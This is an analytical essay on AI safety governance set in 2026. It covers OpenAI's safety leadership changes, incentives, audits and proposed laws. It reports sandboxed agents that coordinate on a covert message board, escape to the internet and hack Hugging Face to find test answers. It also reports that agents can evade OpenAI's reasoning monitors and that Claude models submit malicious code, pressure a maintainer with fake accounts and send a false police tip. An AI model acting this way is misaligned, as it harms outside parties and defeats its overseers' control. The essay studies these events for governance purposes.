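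Managers below the board changed more often. OpenAI set up a preparedness team in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks, such as AI that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in July 2024 the company moved the team's head, Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning without announcing it. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and joined a healthcare team as what he called an intern.

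Madry had been among the researchers who resigned in support of Altman in November 2023, so coming from a university was poor evidence that he was independent.

After Candela left, OpenAI spread the preparedness work across several teams and put a Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance. Its chair serves for one year, which a spokesperson said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Changing the chair every year might slow the normalisation of deviance, but a new chair from the same company has seen the same tests pass without incident. Each chair also has to leave just as they have learned the job. Madry and Candela had also each led preparedness for less than a year.

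In February 2026 OpenAI again filled the post of head of preparedness, hiring Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said they would make changes across the company together, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro came from outside OpenAI, though from a company founded by former OpenAI employees. Working with Altman on changes gives him influence but does not by itself give him the power to halt a training run.

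Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was closer to an insider. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had led safety systems since 2024. He left in July 2026, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, merged the safety and research teams. It was the second such merger in less than two years. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the safety teams now answered to Mia Glaese, whose title expanded to vice president of research and safety, and that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

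A merger like this can help, because safety staff who work beside researchers hear about problems sooner. But it also puts one executive in charge of both the research and the safety checks on it. The Columbia board objected to much the same arrangement at NASA, and BP separated the two responsibilities after Deepwater Horizon.

The words "insider" and "outsider" are also hard to apply to these appointments. OpenAI was founded only in December 2015, so nobody could have had a career there as long as Joseph Clancy's 27 years at the Secret Service. Obsolete calls the first chair of the Safety Advisory Group a veteran after five years.

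| Leader | Post at OpenAI | Came from | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear | Chief executive, November 2023 | Twitch | The board brought Altman back after about 72 hours |
| Madry | Head of preparedness until July 2024 | University | OpenAI moved him to research |
| Heidecke | Head of safety systems from 2024 | Promoted from within | He left in July 2026 |
| Kolter | Chair of the board's safety committee from September 2024 | University | He was still chair two years later |
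| Scandinaro | Head of preparedness from February 2026 | Anthropic | The break-in came five months later |
| Glaese | Vice president of research and safety from July 2026 | Promoted from within | She helped to lead the response to the break-in |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and each was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. They first used the program that supplied their software packages as a message board, then escaped through it to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test.

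OpenAI let three outside researchers, from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, work on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The company had missed several warnings, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out:

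1. On 12 May an agent left the first message for other agents during a training run.
2. In late May a team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
3. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package program. The security leaders who responded did not know about the message board. Their staff fixed the faults they could see, and the tests resumed.
4. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. Within days they were inside Hugging Face's servers.
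5. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI finally led to an investigation, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

On 4 July, OpenAI's staff saw a symptom of a dangerous problem and treated it as an ordinary fault, as NASA had done with foam and GM with stalling cars. But OpenAI's staff had not had years to get used to the danger, and the main problem was that what one team knew did not reach another. A new chief executive from outside would have heard no more about the message board than Altman did, unless they had first changed how staff passed on such warnings.

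The safeguards also covered the wrong stage of the work, leaving a gap during testing. OpenAI had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. It later calculated that the monitoring system it had by August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. The board committee's best-known power, to delay launches, was also of little use because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

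The changes in safety staff cannot have been a response to the break-in. Scandinaro had been in the job since February, and news of the merger came out on 10 July, nine days before the alert. By that day the agents were already sharing Hugging Face passwords and other credentials. The merger is also unlikely to have caused the break-in, since the first warnings came in May. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) described Heidecke's exit as part of a wider change of leadership.

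### What OpenAI changed

| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in and tightened controls on its research systems |
| 7 August | It paused work on its next model, Astra, wherever the work did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | It announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 26 August | It published a technical report and described wider monitoring of training and tests |
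| Late September | It paused training of its newest models again and began a review of agents' activity back to January |
| Around 1 October | It called off the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests |

According to OpenAI (2026), its board's safety committee oversaw the company's review of the incident from the start. But the executives who ran the response, including Altman, Chen and Glaese, had all been at the company before the incident. They made some expensive changes. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. In an MIT Technology Review interview summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Chen said OpenAI had moved between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing resources from training to safety.

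The most promising change is a rule that when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unlike NASA's practice with Starliner, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

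OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about monitoring a model's written reasoning, because the model may not reveal there that it plans to break a rule, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. METR and Redwood Research later tested the monitoring system OpenAI had in July, and METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid it.

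Chen told MIT Technology Review that the known escapes came from one cluster of activity in May and June, under testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. But on the day of the interview, OpenAI reported another escape to the internet, the first since it took preventive measures. The Australian government complained that OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national healthcare system.

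By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised access connected with its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Like the number of GM recalls in 2014, that figure is a poor measure of whether safety was getting worse, because OpenAI was searching months of old records.

The cancelled launch is better evidence because, after its own tests, OpenAI gave up something it wanted. But the delay was short, and by 17 November the research group Epoch AI was already publishing results for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

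On 9 September OpenAI also appointed Paul Christiano, who has a more independent record. He led its research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, then founded a research nonprofit and advised the US government on testing AI models. He is therefore a returner, who knows the technology and the company but took no part in the decisions that led to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the boards of both the company and the nonprofit foundation that controls it. According to the OpenAI Foundation, however, he has a full seat on its own board and on the safety committee, but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

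### Three dismissals and a resignation

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the break-in. He said managers told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and did not put this in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

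The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies, warning that the way the company had explained the dismissals might frighten former colleagues out of speaking freely. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns", in a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

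Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and may not be able to discuss the evidence in public. But the dismissals can damage safety culture even if they were justified, because other employees cannot check that either and know only that someone who dealt with the outside investigators lost his job soon after their report.

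In the similar dispute at Millstone, an outside monitor was already watching, and the new head of the nuclear business soon admitted that the dismissals were wrong. OpenAI relied on its own investigation. An independent monitor with access to the confidential evidence could have told staff whether to believe the investigation's findings, and might have cleared the company.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned at about the same time. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next, and that it should learn from people who run nuclear plants. The company replied that it was tightening its research security, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style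 safeguards*).

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents within weeks of OpenAI's first disclosure, according to the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ's *OpenAI сповільнила навчання нових ШІ-моделей після неочікуваного злому* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei remained its chief executive, and Altman kept his job at OpenAI. The two companies therefore don't offer a comparison between an insider and an outsider, though they responded differently.

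One of the incidents happened in July during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no harm. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", although the institute had chosen the test conditions.

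Anthropic disclosed more in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police objected that detecting and reporting this had taken two months. Anthropic thought the overall impact was minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

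Anthropic's rule is blunter than OpenAI's monitoring but in some ways sounder, because it doesn't depend on a model's written reasoning being honest. However, OpenAI's agents weren't supposed to have internet access either, so the rule will work only if Anthropic's sandboxes are harder to escape than OpenAI's.

In October METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and only secondarily because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public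 evidence suggested.

When the UK institute replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often. More of their outputs also stated that the scenario was a test, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use, much as workers at Gouldner's gypsum plant obeyed the no-smoking rule only when the safety inspector visited.

### How much can so short a record show?

No AI developer has yet put an outsider in charge to repair safety after an accident. Shear had the power but almost no time, and there had been no accident. Scandinaro was already at OpenAI when the agents escaped, so hiring an industry outsider as head of preparedness was not enough to prevent the escape. NASA had a similar experience with George Rodney, the first head of its new safety office. Christiano has been on the foundation's board for only three months.

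OpenAI's existing leaders paused training twice and called off a launch, which counts against the strongest claim for outsiders, that people who built a company will never stop its work. But they acted after their agents had broken into another company, and while lawmakers and researchers were demanding restraint, so no one can say how much they would have done unprompted. The same problem arose with Ortberg at Boeing.

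Agents also misbehaved at several developers within a few months, under different leaders. This suggests the cause was partly how the whole industry tested agents, by giving them difficult goals and relying on the sandbox to contain them. Replacing one company's head of safety would not have changed that practice at the others.

Decisions made without outsiders watching should provide better evidence. OpenAI could publish how often its monitors raise a severe alert, how often staff pause the work within 30 minutes, and who approves the restart. The safety committee's minutes would show whether Kolter and Christiano had ever overruled the executives. METR could also report whether it still gets candid answers from OpenAI's staff, now that its main contact there has left.

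## How do commercial incentives change the answer for AI developers?

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in autumn 2026, thinks AI companies should learn from people who already run dangerous operations. He knows the system he is criticising from his three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

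OpenAI's usual method is "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. In the WBOI interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Robinson said this had worked well for chatbots, but that agents acting in the world need far more redundancy. An airline can cope with a tired mechanic who ticks the wrong box, because other checks should catch the mistake. Robinson said that AI developers had not yet built anything comparable.

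The former OpenAI safety employee doesn't think new rules would be enough. In People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he asks companies to examine their culture too. He argues that the moment calls for humility, which doesn't come naturally to people "who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) reports that he wants the industry to rely on safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation.

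This argument favors outsiders from other industries, but none of the earlier company cases can test it. It depends on whether their skills would carry over to AI and whether a company racing against rivals would let them use those skills.

### What could a nuclear manager teach an AI developer?

Nuclear managers work from standards that took decades to develop, and AI has nothing similar for them to enforce. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) concede much of this point in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, even though they think the comparison with older industries is useful. An engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure the wear, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour by an AI model is a warning or just how the model works. Without a mature standard, whatever the industry already does becomes the standard. An outsider at NASA could have asked why the shuttle kept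 flying with damage its specifications did not allow, but an AI developer may have no such specification. Robinson himself says that controlling autonomous systems will take "new science".

But many of the failures before past disasters were organizational rather than technical. Barkett and colleagues compared the Challenger disaster, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They found pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that never reached the people who could act on it, and oversight that had lost its independence. They see all four problems at AI developers too.

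*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) goes further and denies that AI is exceptional. One lesson it draws from past disasters is that a system can fail even when every part works as intended. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that lesson fairly well, because the agents' message board was a program that otherwise did its ordinary job. A good plant manager would also not need to know how a language model works to see at once that OpenAI's teams were not passing on warnings.

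Kroll and colleagues also point out that software companies already have their own safety discipline, site reliability engineering, which keeps large online services running. Its main tool is the error budget, the amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. A service with a 99.9 per cent availability target, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If a service exceeds its budget, the company delays new features. Executives can usually overrule the limit, but doing so is deliberately awkward and they have to account for it afterwards.

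A monthly budget for outages works partly because outages are frequent, easy to measure and expensive for the company itself. AI developers can't set a similar budget for catastrophes, but the agreement to stop, made before anyone knows which launch it will delay, is worth copying. Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI is a disaster in itself, so they support Robinson's remedy but not his fear of losing control of AI.

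That fear also motivates a better objection, that people from other industries may misunderstand the hazard. An AI system might search for a way around its safeguards, which a reactor doesn't do. Redundancy also works best when safeguards fail independently. If two monitors each miss one attack in 100, independently of each other, both will miss about one in 10,000. If they are built on the same model and share a blind spot, they may both miss the same one in 100. Nuclear engineers know this problem well, as common-cause failure, but they would need someone to tell them which AI safeguards share a weakness. The people who can tell them mostly work for the developers because, as Barkett and colleagues note, the expertise comes from building the systems.

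The field may also change faster than a newcomer can learn it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). At Millstone, more than a year passed between Bruce Kenyon's arrival and the first restart.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, but they class governance and safety culture as slower-moving. A newcomer's knowledge of how to hand over between shifts, or who should approve a restart, would not go out of date with the next model. So a nuclear or aviation manager would probably be most useful running operations, with a deputy who understands the models.

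Companies would also have to choose carefully, because experience in a dangerous industry isn't the same as experience of running it well. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small faults with informal workarounds. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how organisations drift towards disaster but not how often they do. They admit that the evidence from AI developers also fits companies that are learning under pressure. They suggest that companies that are learning should change their safety policies after new safety findings, whereas drifting companies would change them in response to competitors.

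### Founders who are hard to dismiss

Some founders control their companies through shareholder votes. Others have employees and investors who will not work with anyone else, as OpenAI's board discovered when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

Founder control therefore favours an insider as chief executive, but only because it may be impossible to appoint an outsider, not because it makes the insider better at the job. It may also strengthen the case for an outsider lower down, since a board that can't replace the founder needs some other way to challenge the founder's judgement. Korean Air's founding family accepted such an outsider when David Greenberg took over flight operations, though under heavy outside pressure.

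A founder who can't be fired can also accept losses for the sake of safety, but nobody can do much if the founder decides not to.

### Shares that staff want to sell

AI developers pay many of their staff partly in shares. Suppose an engineer holds $5 million in shares, and halting a training run for two months would cut the share price by 10 per cent. Reporting the problem that causes the halt would cost the engineer $500,000. If the engineer plans to sell soon, the buyer would bear most of the financial loss from a disaster several years away. An upcoming share sale encourages everyone to think short term in this way, including the executives who decide whether to halt training.

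William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, argues that decisions about AI risk should include people without a conflict of interest, and should not be left to those with vast amounts of money or power at stake. This favours an outsider, but only if the company pays them differently. A new head of safety who receives the standard grant of shares has the same financial incentive as existing staff from the first day. Deferred cash would be better because the company might not be able to pay it after a disaster. This fits the evidence that companies have fewer injuries when their chief executives hold more of their pay in that form.

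Investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83, and the price had fallen below that. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model, and the shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, citing Reuters. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and investors may have been responding to a legislative plan that Amodei published at the same time.

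Not every insider puts money first. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was willing to give up shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth to remain free to criticise the company.

### Staff who can leave for a rival

The risk that engineers will leave is a reason against appointing a chief executive from another industry. They are more likely to respect an insider, someone returning to the company, or a well-known researcher from a rival.

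The threat can also help a reformer. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading AI experts move between companies based on how serious each seems about safety. Amodei describes using this on purpose in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also objects that a company trying to lead the field makes its rivals race harder, and that even Anthropic's practices are inadequate.

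If the people who worry most about the risks keep leaving, the remaining insiders will on average be more comfortable with those risks, so each wave of resignations weakens the case for promoting from within. Robinson said he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but that the pace inside OpenAI made this next to impossible. Someone who left over safety and later returned would have the engineers' respect and some distance from recent decisions, though such a person might not want to come back.

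### Harm to people outside the company

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of that loss would fall on people other than the developer.

The largest AI developers could pay for more of the harm they cause than most companies could. One of Anthropic's critics calls it a trillion-dollar company, and a company that size could survive a bill that would bankrupt nearly any other. But it will pay only if victims can work out whose model harmed them and persuade a court. If people lost control of an AI system, there might be nobody able to collect damages.

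This incentive gives no reason to prefer an insider or an outsider, because either would run a company that bears the same share of the loss. Only the law can change that share much. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants civil liability and criminal penalties for companies whose AI does illegal things. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants companies to remain open to civil lawsuits even when they have followed every safety rule.

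### When a delay helps a rival

Competition changes a company's cost-benefit calculation more than any of these incentives do. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company that would bear the whole loss from a $50 billion disaster added a safeguard because the safeguard cost $400 million and was worth $1 billion to the company.

Now suppose that the company has a close rival, and that stopping to add the safeguard would hand this rival $2 billion of the company's profits. If the company cares only about profit, it will now add the safeguard only if:

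(fall in the probability of an accident) × (loss) × (share the firm bears) > (cost of the safeguard) + (profit lost to rivals)

The left side is still $1 billion, but the right side is now $2.4 billion, so the company refuses. A leader who is better at spotting danger can't change that, because even a safeguard that removed the example's entire 3 per cent risk would be worth only $1.5 billion to the company.

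For society, however, the $2 billion is not a real cost. It moves from one company to another, and the safeguard is still worth $1 billion for $400 million. If the rival faces the same choice, the results for each company, compared with neither adding the safeguard, are:

| | Rival adds the safeguard | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company adds the safeguard | Gains $0.6 billion | Loses $1.4 billion |
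| Company does not | Gains $2 billion | No change |

Each company makes more money by skipping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. So both skip it, although each would be $0.6 billion better off if both added it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Replacing either chief executive, with an insider or an outsider, would not change any of the numbers in the table.

A rule that binds both companies removes the $2 billion and makes the safeguard worthwhile again. The safeguard still pays if the rule leaves out some competitors, as long as they would gain less than $600 million from the delay. But if each company bears only a fifth of the loss, the safeguard is worth $200 million to it and costs $400 million, even when everyone has to add it. Such companies would obey a rule if they had to, but they would have a good reason to lobby against it. So binding rules and liability work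 better together than either does alone.

### Can one company slow down by itself?

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and improve its alignment. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work, with more than 100 others to follow. Amodei, a founder, said that no safety incident had caused the delay. An insider therefore chose to slow down when no law required it. A leader's priorities still matter, and a delay may hurt a company less than competitors fear.

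But a six-week delay can use up much of a developer's lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. If a company had a three-month lead and the wait held up all its work, 14 days would use up about 16 per cent of the lead, and 60 to 90 days would use up two-thirds or all of it. The actual loss would be smaller, since safety research can continue and staff can still use older models. Even so, the risk of losing ground probably helps explain why the voluntary wait is so much shorter than the proposed legal one. Anthropic describes its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes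 para frenar la IA de frontera*.

A leader could also ask rivals to slow down together, but this is legally risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The White House has since obtained promises from six companies to police themselves. Such promises help while every company keeps them, but in the table above, the company that breaks its promise gains the most.

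### An insider in charge and an outsider who can stop the work

Perhaps the most practical arrangement is to keep an insider as chief executive, so that the engineers stay, and to hire a head of safety from outside with the authority to stop work. That person would owe nothing to the people who accepted the old risks.

Appointing an outsider often fails when the outsider has no real authority. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to have the power to halt work, without being overridden by managers under pressure to ship. Kroll and colleagues describe the alternative as an "official dissident", whom a company appoints to object and then ignores. In experiments on team decisions, appointing a devil's advocate has had little effect when the dissent wasn't genuine or colleagues treated it as a formality. NASA's first head of safety after Challenger similarly did not control most of the people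 doing the checks.

The details of the head of safety's job therefore matter more than the title. The board's safety committee should hire, pay and dismiss the head of safety, because a founder with those powers can press them for a favorable answer. The head of safety's authority has to cover training and internal tests as well as launches, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. The company should write down in advance what would trigger a halt. If the board can overrule a halt, it should have to explain its reasons in writing to someone outside the company.

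Even if the head of safety's post is well designed, halting work still costs $2.4 billion. The head of safety could probably do it once or twice before the board looked for someone more accommodating. The post is most useful when competitors have to stop for the same reasons.

### Evaluators and auditors

In his September essay, Amodei proposed having outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed to the idea and has begun working with such evaluators.

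Outside evaluators working inside a company can learn how its newest systems work while keeping a different employer, which deals with one of the difficulties of bringing in outsiders. They also don't need the engineers' loyalty the way a chief executive does. But they may see a problem and be unable to stop it. Little Harbor's monitors were effective at Millstone because the NRC would not allow a restart until it was satisfied. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation have no such backing, and may grow close to the people they work beside. Decades of mostly successful cooperation with Boeing led the FAA to trust the company when it should have checked for itself.

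Mandatory audits would at least let outsiders in without the company's invitation. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An audit is therefore more useful against carelessness than against an integrity failure. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want to prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

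Three US states have begun to write some of this into law:

| State law | What it requires of large frontier developers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | January 2027 |

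These laws make it harder to hide a problem, and they apply whoever is in charge. They do less to change the decision to race. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.05% of the $2 billion in the example. A reporting deadline also doesn't help a company notice an incident, and OpenAI took 68 days to connect the first warning with the break-in.

Congress is considering stronger measures. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would need continuing assessment by government-licensed organisations.

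Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* warns that if only a few organisations can get a licence, waiting for an assessment could have the same effect as a ban. The worry is reasonable for a company with one product and little cash. But the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford to wait, and the bill would require the GAO to check every year whether there are enough assessors.

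### A speed limit in law

Of the measures on offer, only legislated pacing directly removes the advantage a rival gains from someone else's delay. Amodei's November proposal would apply to frontier companies and has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and not only before a launch.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and regulators could block a launch, a training run or internal use.
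3. Every frontier company would have to accept evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
4. A much more capable new model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could stop companies from training or using models above certain levels of ability until their safeguards had improved to match.

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. It would give people time to study each model before it shaped the next. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would get ahead. He therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would also reduce how much companies not bound by the rule could gain while others wait.

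Some critics cited in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said it would still let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could lead to "safety-washing", with companies carrying on as before with official approval. The second criticism is more serious because it applies to the fifth part of the plan, for which Amodei gives no thresholds. A fixed waiting period is cruder but doesn't depend on anyone measuring danger correctly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would also avoid the measurement problem, by banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development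 until federal rules are in place.

Others doubt Anthropic's sincerity. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the essay but said that the company had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. The lobbying matters more than the essay because a company that bears little of the loss has a financial reason to praise a rule in general but oppose its details.

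President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The table suggests they might seek a slowdown because companies in a race can each make more money under a rule that slows them all, if they would have to pay for enough of the damage themselves.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could stop it. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules. A regulator would need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work, or used to work, for the companies it would regulate. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a regulator could adopt the same rule. But knowledge in this field goes out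 of date so quickly that recruits would be less useful after a long cooling-off period. The regulator could lessen this problem by hiring former AI researchers to design the tests, and inspectors from nuclear power or aviation to decide whether a company had done enough to restart.
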